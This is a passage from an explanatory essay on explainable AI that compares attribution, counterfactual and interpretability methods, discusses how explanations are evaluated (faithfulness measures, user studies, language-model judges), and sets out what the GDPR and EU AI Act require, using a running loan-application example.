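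| Mechanistic interpretability | How internal components work together | Developers, *researchers who study neural networks* | Changing the model, or understanding such models scientifically | Diagrams and other visualizations | The model's internals | Altering a component changes the behaviour as predicted |
| Language models' written accounts | The reasons for one answer | End users | *Deciding whether to rely on the answer* | Text | A prompt to the model | Experiments that alter the supposed reasons also alter the answer |

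The entries describe typical work, and every programme has exceptions. The audience and goal listed for feature attribution come from LIME, for example, although in practice engineers receive most such explanations. The access column also doesn't distinguish between being specific to one model and requiring technical access. Calderon and Reichart class written accounts as specific to one model because the model has to produce its own account, but a user can ask for one without technical access.

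Feature attribution and written accounts are the most similar. If a lender used a language model to assess applications, a loan officer could ask the model for its reasons or look at a chart of which words in the application counted most. Either would explain the same decision to the same person, who would use it to decide whether to follow the recommendation. The lender could then test which helps the officer notice more mistakes.

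Counterfactuals and mechanistic interpretability differ in all three respects. The applicant with three missed payments wants to know how to get a loan, and the developer wants to know why the network behaves oddly. Neither answer can replace the other, but each can help find the other. Under the loan formula, this applicant would need an income of £65,000. In the network, no income would be enough, because income contributes at most 6 points and 6 − 3 − 3.5 is negative. A counterfactual search limited to income would therefore fail, which could lead the developer to look for the faulty component. If the developer then removed the cut-off, the applicant's £70,000 would count in full and the score would rise to 0.5, enough for approval.

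### When programmes compete

Research programmes offer competing explanations when they address the same aspect of an AI system for the same audience and goal. For example, LIME and SHAP compete when a loan officer wants to know which inputs lowered a score and has time for only one chart. Programmes that differ in aspect, audience or goal can complement each other, because a better result in one does not make the other unnecessary.

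Buchholz's cascade implies a qualification to this rule. Suppose a regulator wants to rule out sex discrimination. One team submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and another looks for components in the network that use this information. The teams study different aspects, but the regulator can compare how many cases of discrimination each finds for the same money. If an explanation serves a further goal, the choice of aspect is part of the means to that goal, so programmes that explain different things can still compete.

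Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, did worse than simpler methods at changing the behaviour of language models (steering). These results count against using sparse autoencoders for steering, but they do not show that the features are useless for the separate goal of understanding how a network works.

### Foundations before further methods

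Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, argue that XAI researchers have developed too many methods without first agreeing on clear objectives and evaluation criteria. They want machine-learning researchers to now prioritise definitions, the properties explanations need, evaluation and practical use, but they do not ask for a pause in developing new methods.

They support this with two surveys. A language model answered questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77 per cent proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined explainability or interpretability, and 11 per cent included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them, so the figures are approximate.

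The second survey asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. They mentioned feature attribution 24 times and named 16 different techniques. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people with different tasks may have good reasons to use different techniques, but the respondents' reasons for choosing a method suggest that differences between tasks only partly explain the variety. Ease of implementation or good documentation mattered to 52.9 per cent and popularity to 47.1 per cent, while 29.4 per cent mentioned rigorous research. Almost a quarter had not known which method to choose. The sample is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

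The complaint about the variety of methods is most convincing when the methods compete. If several attribution techniques are meant to show the same loan officer which inputs mattered, and nobody tests them on the officer's task, another technique will not help the officer choose among them. The complaint is weaker when applied to variety in general, because people would still use counterfactuals and circuit diagrams to answer different questions even if everyone agreed on definitions.

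Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar distinction. They criticize methods presented as useful to stakeholders, but largely exempt research on models' internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding. How much research is exempt depends on what the papers claim. In their survey, 31 per cent of the papers dealt with concept-based explanations and 19 per cent with mechanistic interpretability, with some overlap. But 76 per cent of all the papers claimed a concrete practical benefit, such as finding errors in a model. A circuit study that claims such a benefit should have to demonstrate it, just as a paper on a new version of SHAP should.

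Their argument also reveals a weakness in sorting programmes by aspect, audience and goal. Anyone whose method does badly in a comparison can reply that it was meant for another audience or goal. If enough people do this, every method ends up in its own category and none can fail. To prevent this, researchers have to state the aspect, audience and goal before they test the method, along with a result that would count against it. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for much of this in their checklist for papers, including a precise objective tied to the intended stakeholders and claims that an experiment could refute.

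Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the objection that methods often come before theory, as in deep learning, where engineers found architectures that worked long before anyone could explain why. They reply that deep learning could measure its progress by how well models predicted on shared tests, and that XAI has no comparable measure.

XAI as a whole lacks a clear objective, but some parts of it have one. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of counterfactuals, which aim to find the smallest feasible change that alters a decision. Researchers can therefore show that a new counterfactual method finds smaller or more feasible changes than an older one, provided they use the same measure of size for both. To show that a new method extracts better "concepts" from a network, they would first have to define what a concept is.

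## How to tell whether an explanation has worked

Anyone who evaluates explanations has to decide whether success means that the explanation is true to the model, that its audience understands the model better, or that somebody achieves what they wanted the explanation for. For example, a counterfactual method succeeds by its own standard when it finds the smallest feasible change that would alter the model's decision. The applicant who receives the result may still misread it, or may understand it and never get the pay rise it specifies.

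These standards can favour different explanations. Suppose two people predict the lender's decision on a new applicant, who earns £42,000 and has no missed payments. One has read the loan formula and calculates 4.2 − 0 − 3.5 = 0.7, an approval. The other has read only the letter to our original applicant, "With an income of £45,000 you would have been approved." The letter is true, but it applies to someone with one missed payment, so its reader cannot work out the new decision. A reader who took £45,000 for a general minimum would wrongly predict a refusal. But the original applicant may only want to know what to earn before applying again, and if they avoid numbers, the letter helps them more than the formula.

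### Levels and stages of evaluation

Discussions of how to evaluate explanations usually start with *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, in which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers relied on the standard "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers inferred that a system was interpretable because people found it useful. Others declared a type of model interpretable and then worked on improving models of that type. Neither approach helps researchers compare the interpretability of a model that uses few inputs with that of a model that uses few typical examples. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

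| Level | Participants | Task | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the job | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers look for wrong scores among real applications |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers predict decisions about invented applicants |
| Functionally grounded | None | A formal stand-in for quality | A program counts the inputs in each explanation |

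Tests further down the table are cheaper but provide less direct evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy they use. They also want application-grounded tests to include a demanding baseline, namely how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. To connect the levels, they imagine a large grid with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. One row might be a set of lending cases in which a lawyer must decide whether there was discrimination. Patterns in the grid could show which tasks need similar explanations, but every cell would require its own experiment.

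The three levels classify tests by who takes part, but tests with the same kind of participants can examine different things. A study with real applicants could test whether they like the letter, understand it or later get a loan. In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and Langer (2023) therefore sort tests by the stage they examine. They take the stages from the model by Langer and colleagues, in which information leads to understanding, which helps to satisfy desiderata.

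| Stage | Tests without participants | Tests with participants | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory information | Faithfulness, completeness, stability when the input changes slightly | Satisfaction questionnaires | Whether anyone understands the system better |
| Understanding | Size of the model | Prediction tasks, questions about the system, interviews, self-reports | Whether the understanding is of any use |
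| Desiderata | None found | Trust, work efficiency, success at finding bugs | Why the explanation helped |

Speith and Langer filled the table from an existing review, so they treat the empty cell as a preliminary finding. A regulator can check a lender's fairness without participants, as Krishnan recommends, but that check tests the system rather than the explanation.

The usual tests of understanding have weaknesses. Some large models are easier to comprehend than smaller ones, so size is a poor guide to how understandable a model is. People may also "agree strongly" that they understand a system and then answer questions about it incorrectly. Testing whether an explanation satisfies stakeholders' desiderata avoids both problems, but when an explanation fails, a lender must also test the earlier stages to find out why.

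### A measure of faithfulness

Many measures of faithfulness work by removing inputs. In one of them, Most Relevant First (MoRF), researchers remove the inputs in the order of importance that an attribution gives them and record how much the model's output changes. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, use the area under the resulting curve. For a model with K inputs, one simple version is the average change:

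MoRF = (1/K) × Σ |f(x) − f(xₖ)|, summed over k = 1, …, K

Here f is the model, x is the original case, and xₖ is the same case without its k highest-ranked inputs. If the ranking is right, removing the first few inputs changes the output a lot, so a higher average is better.

A loan application with no income entry has no score, so "removing" an input has to mean replacing it with another value. If we use the average applicant's values as replacements (an income of £40,000 and 0.5 missed payments), our applicant's score of −1.5 changes as follows.

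| Ranking | Score after replacing the first input | Score after replacing both | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then missed payments | −0.5 | 0 | (1.0 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.25 |
| Missed payments, then income | −1.0 | 0 | (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.00 |

MoRF gives a better score to the attribution that ranks income first. But if the replacement values come from the applicant with £35,000 and a clean record, the two averages swap, and the attribution that ranks the missed payment first scores better. Each of the two correct attributions from the beginning of the loan case scores better when the test uses the comparison person that attribution was based on. MoRF can therefore identify a bad ranking only after someone has chosen what to compare the applicant with.

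This measure also ignores the sizes of the contributions, so attributions of −100 and −1 would get the same result as −1.0 and −0.5. It cannot score the letter about £45,000, because the letter does not rank anything. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of tests that need no human subjects, therefore sorts these tests by the type of explanation they suit, as well as by the quality they measure and how far they depend on the model and data.

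### When attribution methods disagree

LIME and SHAP often rank different inputs as the most important for the same prediction, and this can happen without a mistake in either. For example, the imaginary lending network, whose score does not change as income rises above £60,000, gives the applicant with an income of £70,000 and three missed payments a score of −0.5. If LIME samples only incomes close to £70,000, the score stays the same, so income gets a weight of 0. SHAP, using the average applicant for comparison, gives income +2.0 and the missed payments −2.5.

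The applicant would learn from the LIME chart that income did not matter and from the SHAP chart that it helped a great deal. Both are correct, because LIME describes the effect of small changes and SHAP describes the difference from an average applicant. MoRF cannot distinguish between them either, because both methods rank missed payments first and so get the same result.

Using more measures does not necessarily settle such disputes. In the comparisons in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), an attribution method that ranks near the top on one faithfulness measure can rank near the bottom on another. If a researcher reports only one measure, that choice may therefore determine which method appears best. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, reviewed fifteen surveys of evaluation and found that existing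 criteria focus on judging one method at a time, so it is not obvious how to use them to compare methods.

### Predicting the model's output

A common test of understanding, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, gives people an explanation and a new input and asks what the model will do. The correct answer is the model's output, even if that output is wrong about the world. The result is the share of correct predictions:

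accuracy = correct predictions / all predictions

The next table compares two readers. One has the loan formula and can do the arithmetic, and the other has the letter and mistakes £45,000 for a general minimum.

| New applicant | Score and decision | Reader of the formula | Reader of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| £42,000, no missed payments | 0.7, approved | Approved | Refused (wrong) |
| £47,000, one missed payment | 0.2, approved | Approved | Approved |
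| £50,000, two missed payments | −0.5, refused | Refused | Approved (wrong) |
| £34,000, no missed payments | −0.1, refused | Refused | Refused |

The second reader gets 2 out of 4 right, no better than tossing a coin. The mistakes appear only because the test includes applicants with different records. If all four had one missed payment, the reader of the letter would get them all right.

A reader of the attribution could also predict the approval at £42,000. Compared with the average applicant, an extra £2,000 adds 0.2 and a clean record adds 0.5, for a total of 0.7. This assumes that contributions grow in proportion, which is true of the loan formula, but the attribution does not state it. The same assumption would lead to errors in the network with the £60,000 limit.

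Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe counterfactual simulation, in which people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For our applicant, the letter contains the answer, but a reader of the formula has to solve 0.1 × income − 1 − 3.5 = 0. Which explanation is better can therefore depend on the test, even when both tests measure understanding.

### Faithful but misunderstood, false but convincing

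Experiments have found that people can misunderstand faithful explanations. A readable model, such as a linear model or a decision tree, is its own explanation, so it is perfectly faithful. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) reviews studies in which people were confused by how linear models were written. Diagrams of decision trees also misled people into choosing the input in the first question as the most important, though it need not matter most for a particular case.

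In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues studied requests to use a copying machine and found that people accept a reason that has the form of an explanation but contains no information. Eiband and colleagues tested such "placebic" explanations with an AI system in 2019 and found that their 30 participants trusted them about as much as real ones. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) call this result worrying in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*. They reviewed 21 comparative user studies from 2015 to 2019 and found only two that varied how faithful the explanations were. The other 19 could not show whether participants would have been just as happy with a false explanation.

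These findings seem to show that a good explanation must be both faithful and understood, but some researchers do not consider faithfulness necessary. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people accept each other's explanations without a guarantee of correctness, and that completely faithful, readable explanations of AI are probably unachievable. By their definition, an explanation succeeds if it gives someone a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the system's behaviour do not contradict. Faithfulness helps but is only one way to produce such a model. A contradiction does not mean the explanation has failed, as long as the person can ask again and revise their ideas.

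This standard becomes stricter the longer people search for contradictions. Jacovi and colleagues leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough. An auditor who looks at applicants with clean records will quickly find a contradiction in the false letter, "We only lend to people who earn £45,000 or more," so for the auditor coherence comes close to faithfulness. An applicant whose one missed payment stays on record will never find one, so the letter can meet the standard for that applicant even though it is false.

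### Whether explanations improve decisions

People who understand an explanation correctly may still not make better decisions. The studies that Sokol and Vogt reviewed had conflicting results. In some, explanations helped less than researchers had hoped, and in others they had no effect or made people worse at the task. Both AI experts and lay people misread explanations and relied too much on models. In the earlier examples, explanations helped people label books and film reviews more efficiently, but did not help the 457 clinicians recognize that an AI system was biased. Sokol and Vogt add that experiments with real experts, data and tasks can give very different results from simplified ones, so an explanation's success with film reviews is weak evidence that it would help with loan decisions.

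Part of the problem is choosing what to measure. Löfström and colleagues recommend measuring appropriate trust, so that researchers can compare methods by one outcome. In an invented example, a loan officer judges 100 past applications for which the researchers know the correct decisions. The model gets 80 of them right.

| What the officer sees | Right scores followed | Wrong scores followed | All scores followed | Correct decisions |
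|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 72 + 2 = 74 |
| Score and a persuasive chart | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 + 0 = 80 |
| Score and a warning about unusual cases | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 | 72 + 12 = 84 |

If researchers measured only trust, the persuasive chart would rank first, because the officer follows every score. The chart also raises the number of correct decisions from 74 to 80, but only because the officer now defers to the model, which would get 80 right alone. With the warning, the officer trusts the model less but makes more correct decisions than either the model alone or the officer with only the score. A useful experiment therefore needs the model's own accuracy as a baseline and must count cases with right and wrong scores separately.

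A company that wants its product accepted may prefer a persuasive chart. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, warn that explanations can lead people to trust a system without making it trustworthy, and compare this to the "dark patterns" that websites use to trick people. They want metrics that take into account an explanation's purpose, what its audience knows and what information the system can provide about itself.

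### Testing the parts of an explanation separately

A test of the whole system shows that the persuasive chart failed but not which part caused the failure. Sokol and Vogt therefore propose testing three parts of an explanation separately and then together: the algorithm that extracts information from a model, the form in which people see it, and the communication through which they receive it. The algorithm mostly needs technical tests, while the other two need tests with people in the setting where they will use the explanation. Sokol and Vogt compare this to software engineering, where developers test each component, then larger modules and the complete program, and finally whether the program meets its users' needs.

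LIME has three independent parts. One turns the input into features that people can read, another generates altered copies of the case, and a third fits the simple model. If LIME's chart misleads a loan officer about an applicant who earns £58,000, the copies may have included incomes above £60,000, where the network behaves differently, or the officer may have misread the chart's colours. Better colours would not fix a problem with the copies.

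Sokol and Vogt also consider correctness and effectiveness together. They consider an explanation dangerous when it is effective but incorrect, like the false letter about £45,000. Program code sent to someone who cannot read it is correct but ineffective, so the effort is wasted. The false letter would score higher than the code in a user study that measures only effectiveness.

A faulty model can also make a correct explanation look wrong. Gilpin and colleagues describe an image explanation that highlighted the hospital's name on a cancer scan. The explanation correctly showed that the model had relied on where the scan came from. A doctor asked to rate this explanation might well call it nonsense, although it had exposed a serious error in the model.

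Separate testing should also save work. A new counterfactual algorithm, for example, would need only technical tests, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. But Sokol and Vogt themselves stress that results from user studies often do not carry over to other settings. Evidence that counterfactuals help people in one field does not show that refused applicants will not mistake £45,000 for a general minimum. The proposal therefore seems more convincing as a way of finding faults than as a reason to skip user studies.

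### Explanations that could turn out to be wrong

Tests with people check what the audience has learned, but some philosophers also require that the explanation itself be open to refutation. Heather Douglas argues that a scientific explanation must provide testable predictions and is suspect without them. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, apply this requirement to XAI to avoid "just so stories", a phrase from a debate in evolutionary biology. Gould and Lewontin objected that biologists who looked for a use behind every trait could always come up with a story, so no evidence could prove them wrong.

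The letter about £45,000 passes easily, because anyone with access to the model can resubmit the application with the higher income. "Your finances looked unstable" does not pass until the lender says which inputs the statement refers to and what result would prove it false.

Boge and Mosig use a formula from the philosophers Schupbach and Sprenger for how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, given background evidence B:

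power = [P(H | E, B) − P(H | not E, B)] / [P(H | E, B) + P(H | not E, B)]

P(H | E, B) is the probability of hypothesis H given evidence E and B. The explanatory power score is close to 1 if H explains E well, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and close to −1 if H would better explain the absence of E. A good test separates rival hypotheses that explain the old evidence equally well.

Suppose an auditor has seen the lending network's decisions only on applicants earning less than £60,000. The auditor considers two hypotheses equally likely: the network follows the loan formula, or it follows the formula with a limit, ignoring income above £60,000. To test them, the auditor submits the application with £70,000 and three missed payments. Allowing for some error, the auditor expects a refusal with probability 0.95 if there is a limit and 0.05 if there is none. A refusal would therefore raise the probability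 of a limit from 0.5 to 0.95, and an approval would lower it to 0.05. The limit's power to explain a refusal is (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the rival hypothesis's is −0.9. Testing another applicant on £50,000 would not have helped the auditor choose between the hypotheses, because both predict the same decision at that income.

Boge and Mosig consider testing especially important when researchers use XAI to learn about the world behind the data. Suppose an attribution shows that missed payments matter to a model's predictions, and an economist concludes that people miss payments because they lack money. The attribution is also consistent with people forgetting to pay. Automatic payments should greatly reduce later defaults if forgetfulness is the cause, but should help much less if lack of money is. The economist needs new data to test this, because testing the model on more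 of the old data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

This demand sets a minimum standard for credibility, but an explanation that passes every such test can still be useless to an applicant who cannot understand it.

### Language models as judges

Studies with people are expensive, and tests without people leave out the audience the explanations are meant for. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues tried to address both problems with XAI-Arena, in which a language model plays a stakeholder and rates explanations. Sokol and Vogt had already doubted in 2024 that replacing people with language models would produce meaningful results, because every setting in which people use explanations is different.

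The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For each rating it received a description of the task and the model, the name of the explanation method, the explanation itself and a role. It then answered eight questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Dimension | What the judge rated | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How clearly the explanation is presented | 5.70 |
| Perceived simplicity | How intuitive it is | 5.03 |
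| Interpretability | How understandable it is overall | 4.82 |
| Faithfulness | How closely it reflects the model's real reasoning | 4.23 |
| Task adequacy | Whether it gives enough information to judge the prediction | 4.09 |
| Trust calibration | Whether it helps people trust the model neither too much nor too little | 3.77 |
| Transparency | How clearly it reveals the model's inner workings | 3.03 |
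| Actionability | How much it helps people take the right next step | 2.89 |

The four roles were a machine-learning developer who wants to debug the model, a data scientist who cares about statistical reliability, a manager who has to make accountable decisions, and an end user without a technical background. None represents a regulator or someone like our applicant, who wants to change or contest a decision.

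The explanations came from SHAP, LIME, a counterfactual method called DiCE and two methods that describe a model's general behaviour. They covered four types of model and both artificial and real data, including data on tumours, house prices and telephone customers. The judge produced 17,252 sets of ratings, and the main results use the 9,988 for explanations without charts. SHAP had the highest ratings for faithfulness and transparency, and DiCE for clarity and actionability. Permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one input's values worsens a model's predictions, was rated highest for simplicity and interpretability.

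The role made a large difference to some ratings. GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points lower in the role of an end user than in the role of a developer. The differences between roles were small for faithfulness and transparency, which makes sense because whether an explanation is true does not depend on who reads it.

To check the language model's ratings, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recruited 48 people online to rate explanations of a prediction about one telephone customer. They compared the model's average ratings with people's for four explanations on eight dimensions, which gave 32 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.693, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The model's ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.87 points.

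This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the 32 pairs mix all eight dimensions. The correlation could be high merely because people and GPT-5.4 both rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability. A lender choosing between two explanations needs agreement within a dimension. Within dimensions, the correlations ranged from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to −0.894 for actionability, with faithfulness at 0.8 and clarity at 0.389. On actionability, people and the model ranked the explanations in nearly opposite orders. With only four explanations per dimension, a random order would match perfectly one time in 24, so Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues rightly call these figures exploratory.

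The faithfulness ratings are the most doubtful, because the judge had no access to the models whose reasoning it was assessing. Its ratings had almost no correlation with MoRF (−0.127). They correlated well with measures of stability (0.66 to 0.75), but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may be partly because SHAP generally scored higher than LIME on both. The judge had each method's name, so its ratings may also partly reflect what people write about SHAP and LIME. Adding a chart raised the ratings on all eight dimensions, including faithfulness, although a chart does not make an attribution more faithful.

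Other language models agreed only partly. Correlations between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the dimension. There was practically no correlation between Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 for interpretability. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend their method for screening large numbers of explanations before studies with people, not for replacing those studies. A correlation of 0.693 may be enough for screening, provided nobody discards explanations based on actionability.

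### Which groups current measures can compare

XAI-Arena cannot yet show how stakeholder groups differ. The 48 participants did not represent the four roles, and the comparison averaged the language model's ratings across roles. GPT-5.4's lower ratings as an end user show how it simulates someone without a technical background. Real end users might give similar ratings, but the study did not test this.

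Prediction tests allow comparisons between groups if every group sees the same explanations. The test cases must also vary enough to expose false generalizations, and the result applies only to the type of question tested.

Ratings of satisfaction or understanding are much less suitable for comparing groups' understanding. An officer who rates an explanation 4 out of 5 and an applicant who rates it 3 may understand it equally well but differ in confidence or in how they use the scale. Ratings can still show that a group dislikes an explanation, which is useful to know before sending it to thousands of people. Faithfulness measures such as MoRF do not involve an audience, so they can show that one group received a less faithful explanation than another, but not how either group understood it.

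The hardest comparison is between groups with different goals. Officers may want to catch wrong scores and applicants to find a change that leads to approval, and a success rate of 60 per cent means something different for each. Doshi-Velez and Kim's baseline of human explanations offers a partial solution, because researchers could measure how much of a human adviser's help an explanation provides:

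relative gain = (with the explanation − without it) / (with a human adviser − without one)

Suppose officers catch 40 per cent of wrong scores without help, 55 per cent with a chart and 70 per cent with a colleague's explanation. The chart's relative gain is 15 / 30 = 0.5. Suppose also that the share of applicants who can name a sufficient change rises from 20 per cent without help to 65 per cent with a letter and 80 per cent with an adviser. The letter's relative gain is 45 / 60 = 0.75. By this measure, the letter comes closer to matching human help than the chart does. Whether the lender should improve the chart next would still depend on how much it values catching wrong scores compared with helping applicants.

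## What law and technical standards require for each group

The law entitles some people to an explanation, so a lender cannot decide entirely for itself whose explanations to improve. If our lender does business in the EU, it must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the AI Act of 2024. The GDPR gives rights to people whose personal data a company uses. The AI Act treats AI systems as products and imposes duties on the organisations that make and use them. Technical standards are more detailed but usually voluntary.

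### The applicant's right under the GDPR

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 usually also lets people ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

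If a loan officer really decides whether to follow the score, the decision is not solely automated, so the applicant may not have this right. But according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. If our lender bought its scores from an agency and nearly always followed them, the applicant could ask the agency for an explanation, even if an officer had signed the refusal.

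In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that anything further was a trade secret. Yet the score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

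A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have had to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. But the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining the decision.

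The Court relied partly on differences between the language versions of the GDPR. The English word "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version, "relevant" in the Romanian and "important" in the Spanish, while the English and German words can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. A company can therefore fail to comply by leaving out relevant information or by presenting it in a form the person cannot understand, much as in Bohlender and Köhl's 2019 definition.

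### What the lender would have to send

The ruling does not settle every form of explanation in the loan case, but it makes some much safer than others.

| What the lender sends | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The formula with two inputs | Uncertain. It is hardly complex, but an applicant who does not read formulas could not use it. |
| The formula with 1,000 inputs | Not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. |
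| The attribution | Uncertain. It names the data used, but the applicant has to understand the comparison with an average applicant. |
| The sentence about £45,000 | Uncertain. It gives a change that would have led to approval, but does not mention missed payments. |
| The note about points, with the recorded income and missed payment | Probably enough. |
| "We only lend to people who earn £45,000 or more" | Not enough, because the lender does not apply this rule. |

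The Court suggested that the Viennese court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This favours counterfactuals, but the Court also held that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The lender could meet both requirements with a slightly longer letter: "We used your income of £30,000 and your one missed payment. We would have approved the loan if you had earned £45,000, or £35,000 with no missed payments."

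The lender could write a similar letter if it used a neural network, because it can test each change by running the altered application through the network. Relying on LIME's weights is legally riskier, because they only approximate the network and the Court requires an explanation of what the company "actually applied". The judgment does not cover approximations, so a lender that relied on them would not know how much inaccuracy a court would accept.

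None of these letters would help if the lender had recorded someone else's missed payment under the applicant's name and the applicant did not recognise the mistake. Another part of Article 15 addresses this problem by letting people check the data held about them. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may need to use both rights.

If the lender objects that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or other customers' data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when that would endanger a trade secret.

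### Deployers and loan officers under the AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it, so a bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both.

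Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the current text, the instructions for use must state how accurate the system is, which foreseeable circumstances could reduce its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. If the provider knows that the imaginary lending network ignores income above £60,000, the instructions should therefore warn the bank.

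This information is broader than an explanation of one refusal. The bank's director might learn from the error rates, for example, how often the model turns away people who would have repaid. However, the instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore does not clearly require every system to produce something like a SHAP chart, provided deployers can interpret the output another way.

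The deployer is usually an organisation, but the person who reads the score is an employee. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act to a program that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care, and finds the same gap. The staff make the decision, but the Act mostly regulates the hospital and the program's supplier. Article 14, on human oversight, is one of the few provisions about the staff themselves.

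Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. In the earlier example, the warning about unusual cases would meet this requirement better than the persuasive chart, which led the loan officer to follow every score.

### The applicant's right under the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives affected people the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. If a loan officer considered the score of −1.5 and then refused the loan, the bank would have to explain how the officer used the score and what else mattered.

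The right also applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant who suspects discrimination has a good argument that the refusal meets this condition, but one who wanted the loan for a new car might find it harder to make that case. The article also does not specify how much the bank must reveal about the model. The bank could perhaps comply by naming the low income and the missed payment as the main elements, without giving their weights.

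### When the AI Act's duties apply

Article 13 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk systems covered by EU product safety law from 2 August 2028.

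It is less clear whether Article 86 already imposes duties. The amendments neither changed nor postponed it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule in the amended provision on dates, which is reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A bank could argue that it has no duty under Article 86 until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

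Under another amended provision, the Act applies to the provider and deployer of a high-risk system already in use before the postponed date only if they significantly change its design after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. Taken literally, this provision would let a private bank keep using an old scoring model after December 2027 without explaining its decisions under Article 86. It is unclear whether retraining a model every month would count as a significant design change. The applicant's right under the GDPR does not depend on any of these dates.

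### What authorities can demand

Regulators can get much more information than applicants. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand access to any personal data and other information they need for their work. Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to prepare technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies with the Act. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

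The amendments of 2026 also strengthened the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising AI. It can order companies under its direct supervision to give it access to their systems and explain them, and during an inspection it can ask their staff for oral or written explanations. National bodies that enforce rights such as non-discrimination can obtain documentation through market surveillance authorities. They are entitled to receive it in accessible language and in a machine-readable format.

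### Standards for different audiences

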